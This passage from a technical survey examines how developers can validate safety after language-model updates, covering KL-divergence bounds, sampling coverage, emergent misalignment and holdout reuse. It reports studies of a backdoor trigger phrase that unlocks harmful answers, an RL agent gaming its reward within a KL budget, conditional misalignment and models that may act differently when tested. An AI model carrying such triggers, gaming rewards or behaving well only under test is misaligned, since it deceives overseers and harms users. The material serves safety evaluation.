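The study also contains the opposite case, a large internal change that did not make the behaviour worse. Training on correct advice shifted Qwen's power-seeking reading by about twice the amount that harmful advice then added, but the share of aligned self-interest answers did not fall. An alarm based on the size of that shift would have gone off after harmless training.

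After training on the correct advice, however, Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests was 19 points lower than the unmodified model's, and the rate for Qwen without reasoning was 31 points lower. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons, so they need confirmation, but they show why the choice of reference matters. A comparison with the version trained on correct advice isolates the effect of the harmful answers. Detecting that ordinary training has weakened a model's refusals requires a comparison with the original model.

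A single average could also have hidden the problem. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, fully harmful training lowered the overall share of aligned answers by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but the share for self-interest alone fell by about 18 points.

Risky financial advice had similar effects, with a fall of 41 points for Llama and a less certain 6 for Qwen with reasoning. These findings come from two fairly small models, and most of the harmful shares had only one training run. Qwen's measurements with reasoning on also came from different servers, which can shift a result by up to about 3 points. The questions looked like test questions, and the study didn't cover models that deliberately behave well during tests. It is still unknown whether reasoning hides as much in larger models.

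### What a small divergence guarantees

Although experiments disagree about how well KL predicts harm, there is a firm mathematical limit on how much harm a small divergence allows. Suppose a score r(y) gives every output a number from 0 to 1, such as 1 for refusing a malware request and 0 for complying. When the output distribution changes from p to q, the average score changes by

Σ [q(y) − p(y)] r(y)

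The outputs that became more likely gained a total probability of TV(p, q), and the others lost the same amount. The score changes most if r is 1 for every output that gained probability and 0 for every output that lost it, or the other way round. In either case the change equals TV(p, q), so it can never be larger. Pinsker's inequality then gives

|change in average score| ≤ TV(p, q) ≤ √(KL/2)

for KL in either direction. The same holds for averages over the validation set, with the mean KL on the right.

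A budget of 0.05 nats therefore limits the change in any such score to √0.025, or about 0.16. The actual change is often smaller. In the earlier malware example, an update with a KL of 0.046 nats lowered the refusal rate by about 7 points, while the limit was 15.

The guarantee covers every score between 0 and 1, including ones nobody has thought of. But it applies only to the inputs in the set, and it offers little protection against rare, very harmful actions. If the possible damage ranges from 0 to 1,000 instead of 0 to 1, the limit on the change is 1,000 times larger. As the earlier file-deletion example showed, a forward KL of 0.05 nats lets a model take an entirely new action 4.9% of the time.

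Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, use this limit to ask when an update is worth adopting. They study agents that rewrite their own prompts, code and tools while the underlying language model stays fixed, but the calculation works for changed parameters too. An update may help with tasks that the agent used to fail while damaging its work on tasks that it used to complete. If the agent fails a share Z of its tasks, and the reverse KL averages at most κ on those it completes, then

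overall change in reward ≥ L − (1 − Z)√(κ/2)

where L is the contribution from the failed tasks.

Suppose the agent fails 20% of its tasks and κ is 0.02 nats. The possible loss is 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08, so the update certainly helps if L exceeds 0.08. L can't be more than 0.2, the value of fixing every failure completely. If κ is 0.125 nats or more, the possible loss is at least 0.2, so this formula can't show that any update is an improvement.

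An update with a large divergence may still be excellent, because the divergence can be harmless. In an example from Cai and colleagues, an agent can output either a or b, which earn the same reward. The current agent always outputs a and the new one always outputs b. The reward doesn't change, but the KL divergence is infinite. A realistic case is a coding model that switches from one correct sorting function to another that is equally good.

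They therefore prefer to limit the change in reward directly. Suppose the developer allows the expected reward on each task to change by at most η on average. Every update that meets a KL limit of 2η² (0.02 nats for η = 0.1) also meets this condition, and so do harmless updates that exceed the KL limit. Both rules guarantee the same minimum improvement, so the KL rule only adds unnecessary rejections.

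That comparison assumes the reward measures everything that matters. If the reward is the share of programming tests that the code passes, an agent could start writing insecure code that passes just as many tests. The reward would stay the same, while KL on those tasks would probably rise. A developer who doesn't fully trust the reward could track both, and have someone read the answers when KL is large but the reward hasn't changed.

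### When the reference model is only an imitation

A developer might limit reverse KL to guard against new harmful actions. How well this works depends on how rarely the validated model took the action. If it took the action one time in a million, a limit of 0.05 nats allows the updated model to take it at most 0.64% of the time. If it already took the action 1% of the time, the same limit allows up to 5.5%.

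Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a language model trained to imitate people may not make harmful actions rare enough. They consider a reinforcement learning agent with a limit on its KL divergence from such a model. The hope is that staying close to the model will keep the agent from doing things those people would never do.

For example, suppose people never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 2.5%, and the agent behaves exactly like the imitator. The KL from the people to the imitator is only 0.025 nats, so the imitation looks good, and the KL from the agent to the imitator is zero. But the KL from the agent to the people is infinite, because the agent sometimes takes an action that people never take.

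Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computer program that could have produced the human behaviour seen so far. A program's starting weight halves with each extra bit of length, and the imitator then adjusts the weights according to how well each program predicts the data. The argument has four steps:

1. Take any program that predicts people well. A slightly longer program makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and from then on predicts whatever earns the agent a very high reward.
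2. If the extra instructions take Δ bits, the longer program has 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. Past data can't change this ratio, because both programs have made identical predictions so far.
3. Once the event happens, the imitator must therefore give the reward-seeking behaviour a probability of roughly 2^(−Δ) or more.
4. An agent can then adopt that behaviour for a total KL of about Δ bits, however long it continues.

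The extra instructions have to describe the goal, the event and the level of reward to aim for, so Δ is small when these are simple. If Δ were 30 bits, the total difference would be about 21 nats, or 0.002 nats per token over 10,000 tokens, which a limit on the average would easily allow. More training data hardly helps, because the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows extremely slowly.

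The theorem rests on strong assumptions. It assumes this ideal imitator, which no computer can run and real language models at most approximate. It also assumes that getting a very high reward is dangerous, for instance because the surest way to get it is to take control of the reward itself. The agent must be capable enough to find such a strategy, and the KL limit must be high enough to allow the one-off increase in KL divergence from switching to it.

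Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an openly available language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. The agent earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. They limited the agent's total reverse KL from Mixtral over a 256-token transcript to 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

The agent learned to send empty messages, which tended to produce empty replies from the student. These counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The agent used most of its KL budget early on to establish this pattern, after which staying silent added very little KL divergence. It could stay silent with a budget of 20 nats but only partly succeeded with 10. Another language model compared the transcripts and rated the original Mixtral's teaching above the 10-nat agent's in 85% of cases and above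 the 20-nat agent's in 89%.

A total of 10 nats averages about 0.04 nats per token over the whole transcript, which looks small. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider the total KL of a conversation instead of the per-token average. When they lengthened the conversations without raising the total budget, the share of empty messages did not fall, and in the 20-nat runs it rose.

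The experiment shows that an agent can amplify a behaviour that is rare in its reference model, with little KL divergence from that model. It doesn't confirm the whole theory. The agent's strategy was simple and bad for the student, but not dangerous, and the researchers did only seven runs, one of which they discarded because it had earned too little reward.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that total variation would be a worse limit here. Moving one percentage point of probability to a common action increases total variation as much as moving it to an action that the reference model never takes. The agent would therefore shift as much probability as the limit allows to the actions with the highest reward, even if the reference model copied the people perfectly. A limit on reverse KL at least rules out any action to which the reference model gives zero probability.

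The argument applies to a validated model if that model still gives some probability to harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Safety tests can't easily rule this out. To show with 95% confidence that a model complies with a request less than once in 1,000 times, an evaluator needs about 3,000 sampled answers with no failures, and that covers only one request. The danger is greatest when the updates train the model to earn a reward, such as user approval in the CodeBot example, because this training reinforces any rare behaviour that happens to earn more of it.

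As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference model, which would give each action the lowest probability that any of several plausible models of the people gives it. If one of those models is accurate, an agent that stays within a given KL of this reference also stays within that KL of the people. The probabilities would often add up to less than 1, and the agent would ask a person for help with the remaining probability. Nobody has yet found a practical way to build such a reference model.

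## What can a fixed validation set miss?

If two models have the same output distribution on every validation input, that shows only that they agree on those inputs. For any finite list of inputs, some function matches the validated model on the whole list and differs from it everywhere else. Large neural networks can approximate such functions.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, built a model like this on purpose. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful requests paired with refusals, and on 100 harmful requests that ended in three "magic words" and were paired with harmful answers. On a test of 330 harmful instructions, 4.2% of the model's answers got the worst harmfulness score, compared with 1.8% before fine-tuning. With the magic words added to the same instructions, the figure was 63.3%.

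The developer needs an extra assumption to draw conclusions about untested inputs. For example, the developer could assume that the validation inputs are a random sample of the inputs that matter, or that an update affects similar inputs in similar ways.

### What a random sample shows

Suppose an update changes the model's behaviour on a share s of all requests. The chance that n independent random prompts include none of the affected requests is (1 − s)ⁿ. If a developer tests 1,000 prompts and finds no change, the 95% upper bound on s is the value at which such a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

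(1 − s)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so s = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.3%

A quick approximation is 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3. The same formula gives the chance of missing a change of a known size:

| Share of requests affected | Chance that 1,000 prompts miss it | Prompts needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | about 30,000 |
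| 1 in 1 million | 99.9% | about 3 million |

A bound of 0.3% is weak for a popular product. Cursor's autocomplete model handles 400 million requests a day, so up to 1.2 million of them could be affected.

The table also assumes that the test detects a change whenever it includes an affected prompt. That is reasonable if the developer compares output probabilities, but a single sampled answer can easily look normal. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a prompt produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. If that probability is 1%, a test that samples one answer will miss the behaviour 99% of the time, but if a million users each send the prompt once, about 10,000 of them will see it.

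A much smaller test can be used to estimate how bad the worst prompts in a large deployment will be. If P is the highest elicitation probability (the chance that a prompt produces the behaviour) expected among n prompts, ln(−ln P) falls roughly in a straight line as ln n rises, so −ln P shrinks by about the same factor each time n grows tenfold. For example, if P is 0.01% for 100 prompts and 0.1% for 1,000, −ln P has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. Two more cuts of a quarter bring it to 3.9 for 100,000 prompts, so the worst of them should produce the behaviour about 2% of the time.

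Jones and colleagues fitted the line to the ten highest values in each test set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. A developer could make this forecast for both the validated and the updated model, and might then notice a growing risk before any test answer goes wrong. But because each line is fitted to only ten values, the forecast depends heavily on which prompts are in the set.

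*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviour in stages. The software samples prompts, keeps the share that produced the most extreme answers, searches near those for others at least as extreme, and repeats. If it keeps a tenth at each of three stages, and a fifth of the last group reach the target, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 0.02%. The paper uses this method to estimate how often 12 models write extremely long answers, sometimes with only 200 test prompts.

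Ordinary red-teaming searches for extreme failures, but it can't measure how common they are, because the testers choose prompts likely to cause them. Eshra and colleagues' method gives a probability of such failures, but only for artificial prompts that their software builds from random numbers. They present the results as a way to compare models and warn against reading them as failure rates in real use.

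### The sample has to come from the right population

All these calculations apply only to the population the prompts were drawn from. Suppose one request in 10,000 is for malware. A random sample of 1,000 requests then has a 90% chance of containing none. The updated model could have stopped refusing malware requests entirely, and it would still be true that at most 0.3% of requests are affected.

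The developer can address this by sampling malware requests separately. If 300 of them show no change, the 95% upper bound on the share of malware requests that would show a change is about 1%. This bound holds only if the 300 are a random sample of the malware requests that users might send. If an engineer made them up, the bound applies only to requests that this engineer might think of.

OpenAI has tested how much using real conversations helps. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) removed identifying details from ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies to predict how often the newer model would misbehave after release. The study covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour and about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments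 of GPT-5-series models.

When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. For prohibited content, such as sexual material, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of prompts that had caused problems in the past. Such prompts are useful for finding failures, but they were a poor guide to whether failures were becoming more common.

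The simulation also had clear weaknesses. Its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue, partly because many rates hardly changed. It also predicted that the model would misuse its browser as a calculator 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live system, such as how tools responded, and less to changes in what users asked.

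A fixed validation set can miss rare catastrophic failures, even if it contains a million real conversations. If such a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of one million has about a 10% chance of including one. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting the estimated failure rate to account for this, as pollsters do when they interview extra people from a small group.

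What users ask for also changes over time, so a random sample of requests taken in March may not represent September's requests. For the typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more within a single deployment than between deployments, though changes to the models' standing instructions account for some of this.

### Extending the result to similar inputs

Ariq and Shahid, whose CABA gate limits the divergence on the most affected stored input, also prove when that limit extends to inputs outside the store. They treat each input as a point in space, using the numbers by which the model represents it, and make two assumptions:

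- Every relevant input z lies within a distance ρ of some validation input.
- The divergence d(z) between the old and new models changes by at most L nats per unit of distance.

The proof takes two steps. For any relevant input z, choose a validation input zᵢ within distance ρ. The gate has already ensured that d(zᵢ) is at most ε, and moving from zᵢ to z can add at most L times the distance between them, so

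d(z) ≤ d(zᵢ) + L‖z − zᵢ‖ ≤ ε + Lρ

Suppose ε is 0.05 nats, L is 2 and ρ is 0.5. The divergence on an untested input is then at most 0.05 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.05 nats, which is 21 times the budget. With a forward KL of 1.05 nats, the chance of refusing a malware request could fall from 98% to about 31%.

To lower the bound to 0.1 nats, the developer would have to reduce ρ from 0.5 to 0.025, a factor of 20. If the inputs vary along a single dimension, this takes about 20 times as many validation inputs. In two dimensions it takes 400 times as many, and in ten dimensions about 10 trillion times. The sensor measurements in Ariq and Shahid's experiment had 561 dimensions. Real data usually vary along far fewer dimensions, but a developer who relied on this would have to show how many.

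Random sampling makes coverage harder still, because the sample has to include something from every region. Divide the relevant inputs into N regions so small that any two inputs in a region are within ρ of each other. If each region has a probability of at least μ, then m random inputs all miss a given region with probability at most (1 − μ)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−mμ). The chance of missing any of the N regions is at most N times this. To keep it below δ, the developer needs

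m ≥ ln(N/δ) / μ

If there are 1,000 regions, the rarest contains one input in 10,000, and δ = 5%, this comes to about 99,000 inputs. A developer who already knew the regions could cover them with 1,000 inputs, one from each, so deliberately choosing rare but dangerous cases is worthwhile.

The assumption about L can fail badly. In the earlier linear model, the update raised the chance of compliance from 1.8% to 99.8% on requests that mentioned a certain product. Two requests that differ only in that mention are one unit apart, but the divergence is 5.8 nats on the request with the mention and zero on the other. L must be at least 5.8, so the theorem rightly offers no reassurance. Triggers such as Qi and colleagues' magic words have the same effect.

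For a linear layer, Ariq and Shahid derive an upper limit on L from the old and new weights, and this limit shrinks as the update gets smaller. Deeper networks need a proven limit on how sharply the outputs can change anywhere in the relevant region; the steepest change found in a sample isn't enough. Ariq and Shahid say they estimated neither L nor ρ in their experiment, so their measured results cover only the stored inputs.

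### Harmless training that weakens refusals

This matters more in practice if learning one thing changes behaviour elsewhere, as it often does. Besides planting a trigger, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on public datasets with no harmful purpose. Two of these, Alpaca and Dolly, contain everyday instructions with helpful answers, and a third, LLaVA-Instruct, contains conversations about images. They trained each model for one pass through the data.

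The researchers then gave the models their 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated every answer from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers with the worst rating, 5.

| Model and training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
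| Llama-2-7b-Chat, Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

A model's starting figures differ because each dataset came with its own standing instructions. These models date from 2023, but the problem persists. In Kaplan's 2026 experiments, described earlier, refusals also fell after training on correct medical advice.

A few hundred harmful requests were enough to reveal this drop in refusals, which a validation set of everyday instructions would have missed. Malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were consistently more vulnerable than other categories of harmful request, so a developer who tested only hate speech, for example, might have underestimated the damage. Thirty prompts per category can reveal a large drop, but if none of the 30 responses changes, the 95% upper bound on the share of responses that changed in that category is still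 9.5%.

### Narrow training that changes behaviour broadly

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the user hadn't asked for. The model then sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice when asked questions that had nothing to do with programming.

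*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found it with other training data. The team generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, with correct and incorrect answers. On 44 test prompts, models trained on incorrect answers in any of the fields were misaligned, while those trained on correct answers were not. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model.

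Later studies differ on how common this is. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time after training on wrong advice. But Kaplan cites a test of nine open models in which only 0.68% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, up from 0.07% before. At that rate, a set of 44 questions, each asked once, would produce no misaligned answers about three times out of four.

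*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, and stopping training earlier could have avoided most of it. Details of the data matter too. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), misalignment dropped significantly when the researchers rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes an apparent cure that came mostly from differences in the length of the training answers.

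The largest comparison so far is from November 2026. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets and tested them with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour. They left out any item on the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour they calculated

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

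so a rise from 50% to 70% counts as 0.4, because the behaviour used up 40% of its room to get worse. The average shift ranged from 0.57 for Ministral-3-14B to almost zero for Qwen3.8-27B. Unlike *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the study found no clear link with model size.

Most studies take the same eight questions from Betley and colleagues. In this study, the share of misaligned answers to those questions was a good guide to the overall amount of change, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but a much poorer guide to which behaviours had changed. Averaged over the eight models, that share was 0.00 after training on insecure code, although discrimination had shifted by 0.18, and 0.00 after training on one set of wrong mathematics, although deception had shifted by 0.31. These are large changes for a standard set of questions to miss, though the study has only one training run for each combination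 of model and dataset, and AI judges scored the answers.

### Prompts that resemble the training data

A model can also behave well on standard questions but badly on slightly altered ones. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. None of the model's answers were misaligned when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

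Another experiment trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20% of the data, GPT-4o almost never gave misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when its standing instructions were to write answers as a Python string, which resembles the training data, 22.3% of its answers were misaligned. For GPT-4.1, the figure was 31.2%.

Wang and colleagues found that training on 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code. But Dubiński and colleagues trained their models on up to 10,000 such examples and still found misalignment when the prompts contained hints of code. The extra training may have stopped the bad behaviour only on the kinds of question that researchers usually ask.

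A product that learns from its users would normally receive mixed data, so this is a serious gap in the comparison with θ₀. The developer can reduce it by adding versions of each important prompt that borrow the subject or format of recent training data, such as the fishing trip. But nobody can write these versions before knowing the data, so an auditor who has only the two models can't write them.

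The comparison can also include inputs that weren't in the original safety tests, if the developer has kept a working copy of the validated model, θ₀. That copy can answer a new prompt just as it would have on the day it passed. This is a strong reason to keep θ₀ itself instead of only its stored outputs.

### Long conversations and sequences of actions

A single prompt tests only the first reply, but some failures appear only after a long conversation. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that the safeguards of current models can weaken over many turns in a conversation. Kaplan cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. In long conversations, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour reversed between the tests.

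The same problem arises with agents' actions. Kaplan also describes a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during training. Further safety training with chat-style prompts made its answers to chat questions look aligned, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

Transcripts of the validated model's past work cover only some of the situations that an updated model can reach. If the updated model stops making a backup that the validated model always made, it then works in a situation that no stored transcript contains. There are also too many possible histories to store, because a model that chooses among 10 tools for 20 steps can produce 10²⁰ different sequences. Ariq and Shahid's guarantee for whole tasks requires the validation inputs to cover every situation that the validated model could reach, not just the opening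 requests.

Better inputs help up to a point. The developer can include long conversations and half-finished tasks, and can have both models carry out whole tasks from the same starting points in a sandbox, a closed environment where mistakes do no damage. Running whole tasks takes more resources than scoring a fixed text, and the sandbox has to be realistic.

Williams and colleagues made some progress on realism with about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using Codex, the company's coding agent. One language model simulated the tools' responses, and another tried to tell the simulated continuation from the real one. At first, the second model mistook the simulated continuation for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, once the simulator had the original record, a matching copy of the code, examples of past tool responses and read-only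 access to network services.

### New abilities, old faults and a changed world

Learning can give a model abilities that nobody thought to test. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that progress in one area can carry over to another. If no validation prompt asks for an exploit, the comparison won't detect that a model like CodeBot has learned to write one. The developer can include tasks that the validated model fails, such as writing a working exploit, and watch for the first successes. That works for abilities someone can foresee, but a new tool is harder to prepare for. Requests written before a payment system existed can't show how the model will use it.

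Faults that the validated model already had can go undetected whichever inputs the developer chooses. If both models recommend the same dangerous dose, the divergence is zero. Such faults can be common. In Domingues and colleagues' tests, the original models gave deceptive answers to between 46% and 70% of the deception items. In a comparison, those answers would be the standard to preserve. To find such faults, the developer needs correct answers to compare against or a new safety test.

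A correct answer can also become wrong. Suppose the validated model recommends a software library, and six months later researchers find a serious flaw in it. A model that still recommends the library shows no divergence, while one that has learned about the flaw diverges sharply. Choosing prompts carefully reduces this problem, because some answers, such as refusing to write malware, should stay right for years. Prompts about medicines, laws or software need a review date, when someone checks whether the old answer is still correct.

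### Choosing the inputs

Ariq and Shahid recommend combining random samples of ordinary use, known dangerous cases, cases on the border between tasks, inputs that fill gaps in coverage, and cases where old and new behaviour are likely to conflict. They haven't tested whether this combination works better than random selection, but the evidence on fine-tuning supports including more than ordinary requests.

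Some prompts reveal problems far more readily than others, and it seems possible to identify them in advance. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), a language model that had not seen any answers labelled prompts by how likely they were to reveal misalignment. After harmful fine-tuning, the prompts with higher labels generally produced more misaligned answers. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations on a prompt before fine-tuning could help predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards.

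Sensitive prompts make the monitor more likely to notice a change, but they can't show how many users it affects, so the developer should report them separately from the random sample. With 1,000 prompts, for example, 400 could be a random sample of recent requests, 300 could be a random sample of malware requests, and 300 could be long tasks and altered versions of standard questions. If no responses changed, the 95% upper bounds on the share of changed responses would be about 0.75% for ordinary requests and 1% for malware requests. The last 300 prompts would support no such bound because the developer picked them by hand.

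Ariq and Shahid advise refreshing the validation set's inputs when the prompts or tools around the model change, and recording every addition and deletion, because changing the set changes which claim the results support. If the developer replaces 50 prompts and the average divergence halves, the model may not have moved any closer to θ₀. Running the current model on both the old and new sets would show how much of the difference came from the prompts.

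## Does the validation set stay reliable when it is used repeatedly?

A validation set can become less informative even if the developer chose it well and its inputs never change. When the developer repeatedly uses it to decide which updates to keep, they can favour updates that happen not to change the model's answers on that set. Its prompts can also get into the training data. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it.

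### Selecting updates that fit the set

Updates can overfit a validation set even if nobody trains on it. Suppose the validated model refuses every harmful request, and each candidate update makes it stop refusing a random 1% of them. The validation set contains 100 harmful requests, and the software rejects any update that changes any of those 100 answers. A candidate passes with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it fails, the software generates another.

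After 50 accepted updates, which take about 137 candidates, the model still refuses all 100 requests in the set, so even a comparison with θ₀ shows no change. But it now complies with 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%, of all other harmful requests. Finding no changes on 100 random prompts would normally put the share of changed answers below about 3%. That bound doesn't apply here because the gate accepted exactly the updates that left the answers to these prompts unchanged.

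A developer can also overfit the validation set using only accept-or-reject decisions. Suppose 400 programs each guess at random on the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the evaluator reveals only whether each program got more than half right. The developer reverses the answers of every program that scored below half, then answers each question by majority vote. After the reversals, the programs average about 51.3% accuracy on these questions by luck, and the vote combines their small advantages. The result is about 69% accurate on the 1,000 questions but 50% accurate on any others.

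*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) studies this problem for holdout sets, the data that researchers keep out of training to test a model. Researchers can easily correct for many tests if they chose all the candidates beforehand. The usual corrections fail if earlier results influenced later candidates, which statisticians call adaptive analysis. A gate on a learning model is adaptive by design, since each decision determines the parameters from which the next update starts.

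One of their solutions limits how many failures the gate may report. If a gate has made 100 decisions with at most three rejections, there are only

1 + 100 + 4,950 + 161,700 = 166,751

possible records of what it decided. Suppose an update changes the answers to 5% of harmful requests. It has about a one-in-a-billion chance of passing a fresh set of 405 prompts. If the learner has seen nothing except those 100 decisions, the chance that such an update passes next is at most 166,751 times as large, or about 1 in 6,000. In the earlier example the gate rejected about 87 of 137 candidates. That allows so many possible records that the argument guarantees nothing.

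### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' main method, Thresholdout, gives numerical answers instead of yes or no. It needs a working set, which the developer can examine freely, and a locked holdout set. For each measurement, the software does the following:

1. It averages the measurement over the working set and over the holdout set.
2. It compares the gap between the two averages with a threshold, such as 0.01, plus some random noise.
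3. If the gap is smaller, it reports the working-set average, so the developer learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
4. If the gap is larger, it reports the holdout average with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

Suppose the average total variation from θ₀ is 0.030 on the working set and 0.034 on the holdout. The software will probably report 0.030. If the holdout average is instead 0.060, it will report a number close to 0.060, and the developer learns that the updates have begun to fit the working set. The measurement has to lie between 0 and 1 for every input. Total variation already meets this requirement, but the developer would have to cap KL divergence.

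The number of holdout examples required grows only with the logarithm of the number of measurements, but the proven guarantee requires a very large holdout even when there are few measurements. For 100 measurements, each accurate to within 0.1, with 95% reliability overall and a budget of ten, the formula in Dwork and colleagues' theorem requires nearly 14 million examples. Drawing a new sample for every measurement would take about 41,500 in total. For a million measurements, or one update a minute for about two years, the formula requires 28 million examples, while separate samples would take about 875 million. A smaller holdout may work well in practice, but the theorem would not guarantee its accuracy.

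*The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a similar mechanism for a wider class of hypotheses. It points out that the reusable holdout can handle only about *n*² bad hypotheses, where *n* is the holdout's size.

### The Ladder

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) introduces a leaderboard method for machine-learning competitions, where teams repeatedly submit models and see their scores on a hidden test set. The leaderboard shows each team's best score so far. It changes only when a new submission beats that score by more than a set margin, and it then shows the new score rounded. Teams therefore learn almost nothing from small gains that are due to luck. For example, with a best score of 80.0% and a margin of half a percentage point, a submission that scores 80.3% leaves the display at 80.0%, while one that scores 81.2% moves it to 81.0%.

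*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) concludes that something like the Ladder is inevitable. It also shows that when one participant holds M accounts, keeping the error below ε takes a number of test examples proportional to M/ε³, apart from logarithmic factors. Halving the error takes eight times as many examples, and ten accounts take ten times as many as one. The same concern would arise if ten learning systems shared a validation set and exchanged results.

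The Ladder suits competitions better than safety monitoring. It only has to estimate the best submission's score accurately, so it gives no score for a submission that doesn't improve on the best so far. But a developer monitoring a deployed model most needs to know which versions got worse.

### How much overfitting happens in practice?

Large studies of test-set reuse have found less overfitting than the theory allows. In 2019, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues examined 120 Kaggle competitions in which participants had repeatedly tested their models on the same data, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

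The same year, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of photographs that researchers had used for years. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and by 11 to 14 on the new ImageNet set. Models that had done better on the old sets also did better on the new ones, and the gaps between models were larger. If years of selecting models on the old sets had caused the fall, the newest models should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues instead attributed the fall to slightly harder images.

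This is reassuring for people who compare a moderate number of models on a large test set. But a gate on a model that learns every minute makes 1,440 decisions a day, often with only a few hundred prompts for each type of risk. These studies also measured average accuracy, which is a poor measure of rare failures that a set misses.

### Test inputs in the training data

A model that learns from conversations can learn from its own tests. If the developer sends validation prompts through the live service, the software may store the answers with users' conversations and train the model on them. Chan warns that models might adapt to an evaluation that runs continually. The risk is greatest when the model learns from implicit feedback, because the evaluation then becomes part of the learning signal.

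To prevent this, the developer can run the prompts on a saved copy of θₜ with parameter updates and memory switched off, and keep the answers out of the training data. Pacchiardi and colleagues likewise want evaluators to suspend a system's learning during each test.

Test inputs can still reach the live model by other routes. Users may send similar requests, someone may publish the prompts, or an engineer may write training examples to fix a failure found with the set. Testing a copy doesn't prevent selection either, because the gate still determines which parameters are kept.

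Leaks can hide a loss of safety. Suppose 30 of 100 malware prompts have entered the training data together with refusals, and the model always refuses those 30. If its refusal rate on other malware requests has fallen to 80%, the set shows

0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 80% = 86%

Leaks can also exaggerate a change. If the training data contained better answers to some validation prompts, the updated model would diverge from θ₀ more on those prompts than on others.

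Searching the training data finds exact copies of the validation prompts but can miss translations and paraphrases. A more direct check is to write or sample new prompts of the same kind and run both models on them. If the divergence between the models on the new prompts differs from that on the old ones by more than noise would explain, the old prompts no longer represent their group. The cause could be leaks, selection or a change in what users ask.

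### Models that recognise tests

Even a secret, unused prompt can look like a test. If a model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently, the result reflects its behaviour in tests, which may not match its behaviour with users.

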